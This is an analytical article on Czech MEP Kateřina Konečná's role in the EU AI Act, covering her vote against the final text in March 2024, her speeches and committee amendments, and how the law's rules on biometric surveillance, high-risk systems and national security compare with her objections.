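# Kateřina Konečná on the final text of the EU AI Act and the vote of March 2024

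## What was Parliament voting on in March 2024, and what was Konečná's part in it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to the risk they carry. The European Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech communist, voted against it. She had followed the bill for her political group, The Left, for more than two years and had presented the group's position in the debate the day before.

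Parliament's negotiators agreed on the text of the AI Act with the national governments in December 2023, so in March 2024 members could only accept or reject it.

### The Left's two shadow rapporteurs

Konečná comes from Nový Jičín and belongs to the Communist Party of Bohemia and Moravia (Komunistická strana Čech a Moravy). In the 2019–2024 term she sat with The Left, a group of left-wing parties from across the EU, and worked on the AI Act in the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). She still sits on that committee, according to the European Parliament's *Kateřina KONEČNÁ* profile page, but is now non-attached, meaning she belongs to no political group.

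Konečná was a shadow rapporteur on the AI Act. A rapporteur drafts Parliament's version of a bill and leads its side in the talks with the governments. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur, who follows the bill, argues for the group's position and negotiates over amendments, but has no veto.

Konečná was already The Left's shadow rapporteur in November 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Madiega, 2021). At that time IMCO was the only committee in charge, and its role was provisional. Parliament later gave the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) an equal share of the bill. From then on, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei was rapporteur for IMCO and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache was rapporteur for LIBE, while The Left had two shadows. In an edition updated in September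 2024, Madiega listed Konečná and Cornelia Ernst, a German member, without assigning either of them to a committee.

Konečná was almost certainly The Left's shadow for the internal market committee (IMCO) throughout, and Ernst its shadow for civil liberties (LIBE). Parltrack's *37 Shadow reports of Cornelia ERNST*, a page from a database of parliamentary records, lists mostly LIBE files, including a 2021 report on the use of AI by police and courts. It has nothing from IMCO except the joint report on the AI Act. The Greens also split the work by committee. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), a press release on the June vote, names Kim van Sparrentak as shadow in IMCO, and the release in which Greens/EFA (2024) welcomed the final law names Sergey Lagodinsky as shadow in LIBE. Police and privacy questions were closer to Ernst's usual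 work, but the two committees voted jointly on the whole report, and neither shadow had to keep to one half of it.

### How the law sorts AI systems

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, modelled the AI Act on the EU's safety rules for products such as toys and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer has to show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. The AI Act applies the same idea to software, with obligations that depend on which of four risk levels the software falls into.

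The highest risk category consists of uses that the law forbids because it treats their risk as unacceptable. The Commission's original list was short, covering manipulation by subliminal techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public spaces. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, usually by their faces, by comparing them with a database. Real-time systems do this as the camera films, while retrospective identification involves searching recorded footage later.

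The next category, high-risk systems, is legal despite the name. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as cars, lifts and toys. Others are high-risk because of where people use them. The proposal named eight areas, including education, hiring, access to public benefits, law enforcement, border control and the courts. Providers must manage risks, test their systems, maintain the quality of the training data, keep the systems secure and make human oversight possible. In the Commission's version, providers in most of the eight areas would check their own compliance, and only biometric identification needed an assessment by an outside body.

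Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and systems that produce deepfakes, must meet transparency requirements. Everything else counts as minimal risk and has no new obligations, although the proposal encouraged companies to adopt voluntary codes. The final law also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many purposes, and stricter ones for the most capable of these models.

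Much of the later dispute was about where to draw the line between the first two levels. Moving a use of AI from the first level to the second allows it under conditions instead of banning it, though whether those conditions are worth much is a separate question.

### From the proposal to the deal

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, had to agree on an identical text before it could become law. The proposal was already a compromise on facial recognition. According to Madiega, police could not use real-time identification in public spaces unless a member state chose to allow it for important reasons of public security and a court or administrative authority gave permission. Other uses, including at borders, on public transport and in schools, could go ahead once the system had passed its assessment. The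 proposal excluded systems for exclusively military purposes but had no comparable exclusion for national security.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a progress file on the bill, lists among the Council's main changes an explicit exclusion of national security, defence and military purposes, and new wording on law enforcement authorities. The Council also added a filter to keep systems out of the high-risk category if they were unlikely to cause serious violations of rights or other significant risks. But it tightened the ban on social scoring by extending it to private companies.

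Parliament took the opposite position on surveillance. On 11 May 2023, its IMCO and LIBE committees adopted a draft position that included bans on biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing. The vote was 83 to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023). (The European Parliament's press release that day, *AI Act*, gives 84 in favour, but the roll call lists 83 names.) Konečná and Ernst voted against, as did two other members of The Left, Anne-Sophie Pelletier and Miguel Urbán Crespo. The group cast four of the seven votes against, and its other two members present abstained.

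Konečná voted against the committee draft before the governments had changed it. This complicates the simplest account of March 2024, in which The Left's negotiators backed a strong Parliament text and turned against it once the governments had weakened it. However, the roll call doesn't record her reasons. She could have opposed the draft for going too far, for not going far enough, or over a clause that had little to do with surveillance.

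The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. On biometrics it went well beyond the Commission:

| Use of AI | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public spaces | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned completely |
| Retrospective identification | Allowed as high-risk | Banned, except for severe crime and with a judge's prior authorisation |
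| Face databases built by indiscriminate scraping of social media or CCTV | No specific ban | Banned |

Parliament's June 2023 position was the high point for limits on surveillance. It also sought to ban predictive policing, emotion recognition and systems that sort people biometrically by sensitive characteristics. Anyone deploying a high-risk system would first have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. But some provisions were looser than the Commission's proposal and favoured industry. The Commission would have classed any system in a listed area as high-risk, whereas Parliament added the condition that the system must pose a "significant risk". Parliament also exempted most research and free, open-source components.

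Parliament still had work to do on the bill after that vote. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Akt o umělé inteligenci* (2023), shows that Tudorache immediately asked for the file to go back for negotiations with the other institutions, telling the chamber, "In fact, we start tonight." Parliament agreed.

These negotiations, called trilogues, are closed meetings in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission try to agree on one text. The three sides met in June, July, September and October 2023. Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the last round ran for more than 37 hours and ended with a deal on 8 December.

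Parliament gave up its complete ban on real-time identification, and the final text lets police use it in public spaces in listed cases. Parliament also gave up its near-ban on searching recorded footage, which the law instead regulates as high-risk. The Council got the leeway for the police and the clear exclusion for national security that it had wanted.

The member states and Parliament still had to approve the text. Clark (2024) reported in *EU's AI Act passes crucial parliament vote* that the member states' ambassadors did so at the start of February 2024, after some doubt about France and Germany. On 13 February, Parliament's IMCO and LIBE committees approved the deal by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Seven members had voted against the Act in May 2023, so the rapporteurs lost very little support in the committees by giving way on biometrics.

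### One vote, no amendments

In March 2024, the two committees put the whole agreed text to the plenary as a single amendment, Amendment 808, which would replace the Commission's entire proposal. The Czech edition of the European Parliament's official voting list for 13 March, *Výsledky hlasování* (2024), records only one vote on the AI Act. It was on the provisional agreement, Amendment 808, with 523 for, 46 against and 49 abstaining. MEPs did not vote separately on the biometric rules or any other article.

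Parliament votes first on a provisional agreement as a whole, because each side has accepted things it dislikes in return for things it wants. If Parliament rewrote one article, the Council would no longer be bound to the rest, and the talks would have to resume. If the agreement passes, any competing amendments fall without a vote.

A group can try to get around this, as The Left did that same day with the European Media Freedom Act, which had also come out of a trilogue and was voted on just before the AI Act. The Left had three amendments to it and asked Parliament to vote on amendments instead of on the provisional agreement. Parliament rejected the request by 535 to 56, with 18 abstentions. It then approved the agreement by 464 to 92, with 65 abstentions, and The Left's amendments fell.

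So the single vote was a default that a majority could have set aside. The voting list shows no such request for the AI Act from The Left or anyone else, and no amendments from any group. It is unclear why The Left tried on the Media Freedom Act but not on the AI Act. It may have expected the attempt to fail. The margin on the Media Freedom Act suggests that it would have failed, but the group would have had to decide before it knew that result.

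Parliament handled bills without a provisional agreement differently that day. On toy safety, members voted on dozens of amendments separately, and one failed by 301 to 309. On trade measures for Ukraine, they passed a single batch of amendments by 296 to 270, then sent the file back for negotiation under Rule 59(4), which Tudorache had invoked for the AI Act in June 2023. At that stage, members could still change a bill in the chamber. By March 2024 the AI Act was past it and was one of seven provisional agreements on the list. Parliament approved all seven without voting on any amendments.

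Critics had to vote on the text as a whole. A member who liked the duties on high-risk systems but detested the exceptions for police could not vote on them separately. Members also could not vote for the text of June 2023, which was no longer on offer. Voting against the final text meant rejecting even the bans that had survived the trilogue. Abstaining let a member withhold support without opposing the law.

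After the Council also approved the law, the two institutions signed it in June 2024. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force in August. Konečná is on record as voting against it, but MEPs voted on the law as a whole, so only her statements can show which parts she opposed.

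## What did Konečná object to, and had her objections changed?

In the debate of 12 March 2024, Konečná objected that the final text of the AI Act allowed biometric surveillance and put profits before safety. Her objections had partly changed since June 2023, when she attacked Parliament's own version in a speech about schools and workplaces that didn't mention biometrics. Both times, she argued that the EU cared too much about being first and that a weak law would signal that surveillance was acceptable.

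### The speech of March 2024

Konečná spoke in Czech for The Left. Her speech is seven sentences long in the European Parliament's verbatim record, and she discussed the politics of the deal for more than half of it before turning to AI.

Konečná began by saying she hoped the next Commission president would not again be someone with "a furious desire to be first at something" and to go down in history, whether the regulation was good or bad. She made clear that she meant the current president, Ursula von der Leyen.

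Konečná gave no evidence about von der Leyen's motives, though speakers in the chamber that day were clearly proud of being first. Benifei called the Act the world's first binding law on AI, and Tudorache said, "No ifs, no buts, no later." Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, said the vote would conclude more than five years of intensive work. Almost three of those years had passed since the Commission's proposal, so the process as a whole was hardly rushed. Konečná had a better case that the last stage was. Breton recalled 38 hours of talks in December 2023 and called them the longest trilogue negotiation ever. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens called their length "ridiculous", though she was pleased with the result.

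Konečná also hoped that the next Parliament would not let itself be pushed into a deal at any cost just to please such a president, implying that this one had. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, had said a few minutes earlier that Parliament "held its ground" against enormous corporate pressure, and he blamed the Council for any shortcomings in the law. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said that negotiators couldn't get a ban on real-time biometric surveillance past the member states.

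Vitanov's and Hahn's account fits the trilogue better, because it was the governments that wanted more leeway for the police, and Konečná didn't mention them. Perhaps Parliament gave way to them more easily because it was in a hurry to be first, but she didn't make that argument.

On the law itself, she said there had been a chance to do something positive by banning the biometric surveillance of citizens and ensuring the safe use of AI. She thought Parliament had missed it, because "the current text permits biometric surveillance". That could cover live facial recognition, searches of recorded footage or both, and she didn't say which she meant, who would be watching or under what conditions. Jean-Lin Lacapelle of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, who spoke immediately before her, took the opposing side and was more specific. He welcomed the use of AI by police to look for kidnap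 victims, investigate terrorist threats and fight child abuse material.

In the same sentence, she said that the profits of the richest had won out over *bezpečnost*, which can mean safety or security in Czech. She probably meant safety, since she had just mentioned safe use and then mentioned health. She did not name any company or clause of the law.

Others made similar complaints. Amnesty International's adviser Mher Hakobyan said in *EU* (2024), a response to the vote, that the EU and its member states had put the interests of industry and law enforcement ahead of people's rights. Van Sparrentak said the lobbying against rules was unprecedented, and regretted that mandatory testing would cover only the largest language models and image generators. Konečná could have used that limit as an example. Hahn thought big technology companies would cope with the bureaucracy more easily than small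 ones.

But plenty of members thought the law asked too much of business. Axel Voss, a German conservative, complained that Europe lost out on innovation because it protected everything and everyone. It's hard to say that profit simply "won" when the companies' usual allies in the chamber were unhappy too. Konečná may have been right about particular clauses, but she would have had to name them to make that case.

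She ended by rejecting the text. She said that even being second was better than signalling to the world that snooping on citizens and endangering health were fine. Her word for snooping, *šmírování*, is colloquial and contemptuous, close to "peeping". She didn't explain the reference to health. It may come from an amendment she had tabled in committee about healthcare AI not covered by the rules for medical devices, such as systems that affect how hospitals allocate resources.

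### What she had said in June 2023

Konečná had spoken earlier, on 13 June 2023, in the debate on Parliament's negotiating position (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). She opened with the same theme in a milder tone. Being first in the world was "certainly" a very ambitious goal for the EU, she said, but the rules should also be ambitious and protect people's fundamental rights and health. She thought the text from the two committees did not meet this standard.

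Konečná's main complaint was about high-risk systems. She argued that AI is always high-risk when it decides who gets into a school, assesses job applicants or helps decide whom to dismiss, so the strictest rules and checks should always apply. She said they would not apply automatically under the committees' text, which was accurate because Parliament had added a "significant risk" condition. Parliament was more lenient than the Commission on this point.

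She also objected that the text let employers use AI to monitor workers without their consent, a practice she wanted banned. She called it a "corporate dystopia" in which bosses follow an employee's every step, and asked whether the EU really wanted to show that this was all right in Europe. Benifei had said in the same debate that employers would have to discuss workplace AI with the unions and inform the workers affected. These requirements would give workers notice and some collective influence, but no individual right to refuse.

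The speech largely explains why she had voted against the committees' draft a month earlier. She thought the draft was too weak, at least on education and work.

In June 2023, Konečná was still willing to accept the whole text if Parliament adopted a series of amendments she and Ernst had tabled. Otherwise, she could not support it. By March 2024, no amendments were under consideration, so she could no longer seek changes in return for her support.

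### The amendments failed

Parliament voted on the amendments the next day. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a news report on the vote, says that the plenary made no changes to the version the committees had adopted. All the amendments, including those from Konečná and Ernst, must therefore have failed.

It is harder to say which amendments were theirs. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023), a list on a website that tracks votes in Parliament, gives the amendments' numbers and the articles concerned but not who proposed them. Amendment 781, for example, was to Article 6(2), which deals with the classification of high-risk systems, Konečná's main complaint. Several others would have added items to Article 5, the list of banned uses, where a ban on monitoring workers would fit. Any of these could have come from The Left, but their subject matter alone doesn't prove it.

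Konečná's vote on 14 June 2023 is also unconfirmed. The minutes, in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023), record that Parliament approved the text but give no names. If she kept to her condition, she voted against, abstained or did not vote.

There is better evidence of what she wanted earlier in the process. Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)* collects the changes to the Commission's proposal that she signed in committee. Most date from the first half of 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that the two lead committees debated some 3,000 amendments from all sides on 30 June that year.

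Her committee amendments were much more sweeping than either speech:

| Subject | Committee amendments, 2022 | Speech, June 2023 | Speech, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification in public spaces | Ban, both real-time and retrospective | No mention | Main objection to the text |
| AI in education, hiring and dismissal | Ban | Always high-risk | No mention |
| Monitoring of workers | Ban | Ban | No mention |
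| National security | Limit on any exemption | No mention | No mention |

One amendment on biometrics would have stopped companies from selling remote identification systems that anyone could use in public spaces or online, and banned the use of these systems in public spaces. This was far wider than the Commission's ban. Other amendments would have banned emotion recognition, the bulk collection of faces from social media and CCTV, and the use of AI to predict crime.

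These amendments are not consistent with one another. Two of them contain nearly the same list of banned uses, but only one exempts credit scoring by small providers for their own purposes. A third describes AI in hiring as high-risk, which would make no sense if the law banned it. Members often table alternatives as fallbacks and sign one another's drafts, so every line may not be her settled view. Still, she clearly wanted strict limits on biometric surveillance long before March 2024.

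### Why did biometrics come to the front?

Konečná's objections probably changed mainly because the text did. In June 2023, the text before Parliament already contained most of what she had asked for on biometrics. It fell furthest short of her demands on education and work, so it made sense to use her speaking time on those. The trilogue then weakened the ban on biometrics, and that became her main objection. This is an inference, because she never explained the change.

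But when Konečná spoke in June 2023, nobody could be sure that Parliament would keep the ban on real-time biometric surveillance. CNN Prima News, a Czech news site, described the issue as probably the biggest dispute in Parliament at the time. Vitanov warned in the debate that amendments from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) would make the bans meaningless. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the EPP, defended them as targeted exceptions for finding missing children, preventing terrorist attacks and fighting serious crime. He pointed out that most abducted children who don't survive die within three hours of disappearing. Parliament kept the ban, and a statement by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, which EUbusiness (2023) published on the day of the vote, praised it for protecting people against live facial recognition.

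So she did not address the most contested issue in the bill while it was still undecided. She may have left it to Ernst, who usually worked on civil liberties, or to the larger groups that were already defending the ban.

Her silence about workers in March 2024 is harder to explain. The final text gave them some protections. Benifei cited the ban on emotion recognition at work and the duty to inform workers, and Ernst also welcomed better protection in the workplace. But these measures were not the ban on monitoring that Konečná had demanded. She may have thought them good enough, or she may have had no time to mention workers in a speech of about 130 words.

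Konečná raised a similar objection in both speeches. In 2023 she feared that the EU would approve the monitoring of employees, and in 2024 that it would approve the surveillance of citizens. She used the same Czech noun, *sledování*, for both.

### National security and the police exceptions

No known statement by Konečná, whether on her own pages, in the Czech press or in a written explanation of vote, addresses the national security exclusion or the individual police exceptions in the final text. She mentioned neither in her March 2024 speech.

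Her committee amendments of 2022 dealt with both, but they were about the Commission's proposal. Two of them would have deleted the exception that let police use real-time identification to find people suspected of serious crimes. Under one amendment on national security listed on Parltrack, systems used exclusively by member states might be exempt, but exemptions could not stop EU law from applying to any activity it already covers. This seems to have been meant to keep governments from treating ordinary police work as national security. She took this position before the Council adopted its own explicit exclusion. She probably disliked the final exclusion, but she isn't on record as saying so.

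Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan member who belonged to no group, spoke straight after Konečná and was more specific. She blamed the exceptions on the Council and said they opened the door to "hard-core authoritarianism". As a reason to distrust governments with such powers, she said that Spain had spied on Catalans with Pegasus spyware while the EU institutions looked on with indifference. Konečná did not name any government or past abuse.

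### Was no law better than this one?

Konečná's main argument was that the EU should be second with a good law rather than first with a bad one. Nobody in the debate answered her by name. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens, who spoke later, came closest to answering her. He agreed that the law was weaker than Parliament had wished and said he would have loved a complete ban on biometric facial recognition. But he thought the law was "much better" than no regulation, which he called an "AI Wild West".

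Lagodinsky said that a vote against the Act would throw away, among other things, the ban on emotion recognition for students and employees, the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and the rules for general-purpose AI models. To this list Vitanov added stricter safeguards on biometric identification and more power for individuals in dealing with AI. Hahn said that the negotiators had put important legal hurdles in the way of real-time surveillance and improved on the Commission's proposal, but that she would have liked stronger protection of civil rights.

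Breton hardly addressed Konečná's complaint when he defended the law. He called it a historic and balanced compromise, but he meant a balance between managing risk and promoting innovation. He didn't discuss facial recognition in either of his speeches.

Lagodinsky compared the law with having no law, while Konečná compared it with a better one that might come later. Her objection is harder to defend on his comparison, even on biometrics. Without the AI Act, data protection law would still have restricted what police could do with people's faces, but there would have been no EU-wide ban on live facial recognition for the exceptions to weaken.

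Her argument works only if a ban with exceptions can be worse than no ban. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, made that case more fully than she did. He said the Act meticulously regulated how to introduce a high-tech surveillance state instead of protecting people from one. A government that wants cameras with facial recognition can now point to a list of approved purposes, whereas before it would have had to justify using them at all. Konečná had seen this danger in 2022. One of her committee amendments would have stated that the ban, with its exceptions, gave police no legal basis for using the technology and did not weaken existing protections.

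The Act's effect abroad also lends some support to her point about signals. Tudorache told the chamber that Europe should export rules as well as make them. If other countries copy the Act, they may copy the exceptions too, perhaps with weaker courts to limit their use.

She didn't explain how being second would have produced a better law. A new Parliament would have faced many of the same governments, which had already refused a complete ban. Elections were due in June 2024, so nobody could know whether the next Parliament would ask for one. Meanwhile, the bans that Parliament had won would have had to wait. Her argument is strongest if the exceptions would make surveillance more common than it would be with no law. She said they sent the wrong signal but offered no evidence that they would have that effect.

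## Does the law allow what she said it allows?

The law largely allows what Konečná said it allows. The AI Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public spaces, but it lets member states make exceptions, and its rules on recorded footage are much looser. It doesn't apply to national security. Her claim that the text "permits biometric surveillance" was true, though she left out the ban and the conditions. Her charge that profit came before safety is harder to prove from the 2024 text, but changes the EU made in 2026 give it some support.

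### Live identification by police

Article 5(1)(h) of the adopted text prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a person suspected of a crime listed in Annex II, if that crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

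The list of crimes comes from the 32 offences in the EU's law on arrest warrants, according to the European Commission's *Recital 33*, one of the explanatory notes that open the Act. Annex II keeps half of them. Those it keeps include terrorism, murder, drug trafficking and kidnapping, as Springlex's *Annex II List of criminal offences* shows.

Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law that allows live identification, and the state can choose to allow it for only some of the purposes. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although registration can wait in urgent cases.

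Each use then needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, police can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

The authorisation must limit when and where the search takes place and whom it targets. Police can't make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone. They must report each use to the data protection authority and to the authority that supervises AI products. The Commission publishes yearly figures based on national reports.

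These are serious restrictions. A judge can decide where the system is used and for how long, but to find one suspect in a crowd, it still has to scan the face of everybody who walks past the camera.

The ban also covers only use by law enforcement. If a shop or a football club uses live facial recognition, data protection law applies instead of Article 5(1)(h). The ban doesn't stop companies from developing and selling these systems, as the law firm Freshfields points out in its guide *EU AI Act unpacked 28*.

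### Recorded footage

The Act treats retrospective identification as high-risk rather than banning it. Article 26(10), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires police who search footage for a suspect or a convicted person to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The authorisation can come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. For live searches the administrative authority must be independent, but Article 26(10) does not use the word "independent".

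There is no list of crimes and no minimum sentence. Police also need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they base the search on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception is large because identifying an unknown person is one of the main reasons to search footage.

Article 26(10) does forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of a crime or a missing person. According to the European Commission's *Recital 95*, police should search only a closed set of legally acquired footage and should not let the searches lead to indiscriminate surveillance. Member states can pass stricter laws on live and retrospective identification.

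### One robbery, three searches

Suppose a man robs a jeweller's in a city with a large camera network, and the police have a picture of his face.

Police can't use live identification to find him if he acted alone and unarmed, because Annex II covers robbery only if it is "organised or armed". If he had a gun, they can, provided that national law allows live identification for this crime and a judge agrees. The judge might approve two days at the main railway station, but a month on every camera in the city would be hard to justify as strictly necessary.

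Now suppose the police search the same footage a week later. Freshfields explains that the Commission's guidelines treat a search as retrospective when the person has probably left the place before the system processes the image. This search would therefore be retrospective, and it would no longer matter whether the robber was armed. Article 26(10) requires authorisation if police already suspect a particular man and want to trace his movements, but probably not if they only want to find out who he is.

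However, Article 26 won't apply to these systems until 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gives police systems already in use by then until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. In December 2026, data protection law and national law therefore govern police searches of recorded footage.

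Finally, suppose that an intelligence service runs the search because it thinks the robbery financed a terrorist group. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. This exclusion applies even to the banned practices, according to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the guidelines. The service could search live or recorded footage without meeting any condition in the AI Act, though it would still have to follow its own country's laws and human rights law.

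Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose of the search, not the name of the agency. If the service searches the footage to help police solve an ordinary robbery, it is doing law enforcement and the Act applies. But the government describes the purpose, often in secret, so outsiders will struggle to check it.

| Search | Position under the AI Act | Robberies covered | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
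| Police, live | Banned unless an exception and a national law apply | Armed or organised | Before use, or requested within 24 hours if urgent |
| Police, a week later | High-risk, with rules from December 2027 | Any | Requested within 48 hours, but not for initial identification |
| Intelligence service, for national security | Outside the Act | Any | None under the Act |

Konečná's short claim fits all three kinds of search, but it is least fair to the rules on live identification, which ban it by default and require police to meet several conditions before using it. The claim is fairer to the rules on recorded footage. The national security exclusion is the widest gap, though strictly speaking the Act excludes that surveillance from its scope rather than permitting it.

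She also said nothing about the other bans in Article 5, several of which resemble her own amendments of 2022. The Act prohibits building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV, and it prohibits using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Some of these bans are narrow. The ban on predicting crime, for example, covers only predictions based solely on profiling or on a person's character traits. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime.

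### Did profit beat safety?

The provision that best supports Konečná's charge is Article 6(3). Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, that normally count as high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a system on that list escape if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
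- look for patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgement
- prepare material for an assessment

The company that provides the system decides whether it qualifies. It has to document its reasoning, register the system and show the documents to an authority on request, but nobody has to approve the decision in advance. High-risk status brings expensive duties, so companies have an incentive to decide that their products are not high-risk.

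One sentence in Article 6(3) closes much of this gap by making any system that profiles people always high-risk. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate how someone performs at work. Software that scores job applicants would therefore be high-risk, though software that only converts CVs into a standard format could probably avoid that classification.

Article 6(3) is a concession to business, but a limited one. It is also a poor example of companies defeating Parliament, since Parliament itself had asked for a "significant risk" condition.

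The Commission later proposed, in the Digital Omnibus, to free companies from registering systems used only for narrow or procedural tasks, according to Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain*. The final law kept registration but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system not to be high-risk, so the public can see which condition a company relied on but not its reasoning.

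Companies have also had to apply Article 6 without much official help. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026. In July 2026 it still had only a draft, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### Hiring and monitoring at work

The final text comes close to meeting Konečná's 2023 demand that AI used in admissions, hiring and dismissal always count as high-risk. Annex III includes admissions scoring, CV screening and interview scoring, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations*, a guide for companies. Most software that judges individuals this way profiles them, so its makers can't use the exemption.

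The workplace monitoring she wanted to ban is still legal. Annex III classifies performance monitoring as high-risk, and Article 26(7) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives beforehand. Workers in countries with stronger labour laws may have a right to refuse, because the Act leaves those laws in place.

The ban on emotion recognition at work already applies, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The duty to inform workers about high-risk systems starts only in December 2027.

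### Criticism from campaigners and lawyers

Campaigners criticised the biometric rules in more detail than Konečná did. Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, and the ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which campaigns for migrants' rights, objected that the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. Police and border guards can still use the technology, which the Act classes as high-risk. Amnesty complained that the Act gives migrants and refugees weaker protection than other people.

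Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog in December 2024 argued that the Act's rules on live identification have vague exceptions and insufficient safeguards, and fail to harmonise the law across the EU. The wording partly supports them. A threat to life must be imminent, but a terrorist attack need only be "foreseeable", which a cautious police chief could say of almost any large public event. Each member state also writes its own detailed rules on authorisation, so the same request could be approved in one country and refused in another.

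Defenders of the Act can answer that EU law had few specific limits on facial recognition before. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, describes the three exceptions as narrow. Even EDRi, which had campaigned for a full ban, sees value in the bans that remain. Its *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argues that accepting the need for any AI bans could set an important global precedent, and lists ways to use the existing ones against mass surveillance.

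How much the bans are worth depends on whether anyone enforces them, and Hungary soon gave the EU a reason to try.

### Hungary and the first test of the ban

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on them two days later, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament effectively banned LGBTQI+ demonstrations, including Budapest Pride, and made it an infraction to take part in a banned demonstration. It also created a legal basis for using facial recognition, according to the civil society analysis *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*. Eucrim's *Hungary* reports that participants risked a fine of up to €500 and that police could now use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence.

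Article 5 prohibits police from searching for marchers live, because attending a banned march isn't on the list in Annex II and the €500 fine falls far short of the four-year sentence threshold. Benifei said that the Hungarian law appeared to enable a use "clearly falling under the AI Act's prohibitions". A Commission spokesperson was more careful, saying its legality would depend on whether the police used real-time or retrospective software, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

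If officers film a march and identify people from the footage some days later, the live ban doesn't apply, and neither does Article 26(10) yet. The officers may still violate data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Campaigners argued that the Hungarian system works in near real time and so falls under the ban. The Act's recital 17, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, gives them some support because it rules out using minor delays to get around the rules, but it doesn't define "minor" in minutes or hours.

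AlgorithmWatch (2025) warned three days before Budapest Pride that using facial recognition there would break EU law. It launched a petition with other organisations at the same time for a full ban on face recognition in public spaces. It was relying on the Act against Hungary while asking for something much stronger, and the Act does seem to offer only partial protection.

Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June with the city's formal backing. In September, before a Pride march in Pécs, three civil liberties groups urged the Commission to start infringement proceedings, which can take a member state to court for breaching EU law (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). The bans had become enforceable on 2 August 2025, but in early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice.

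### Italy and France

On 30 July 2026, Italy's Chamber of Deputies halted a vote on a new law on facial recognition and video surveillance after criticism from the opposition, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). Two months later, Italy had begun using facial recognition in real time, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026). Police who use it need both a national law and authorisation for each use.

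France has extended its limits on facial recognition in algorithmic CCTV until the end of 2030. But French police can still compare a camera image with their criminal records database during an investigation, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition CCTV Ban* (2026), an article by a company that sells face recognition software. So although people in France may be protected from live face scans in the street, police can still run a retrospective search using the recording.

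### What the EU changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the ban on live identification or its exceptions. It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay covers AI in education, employment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

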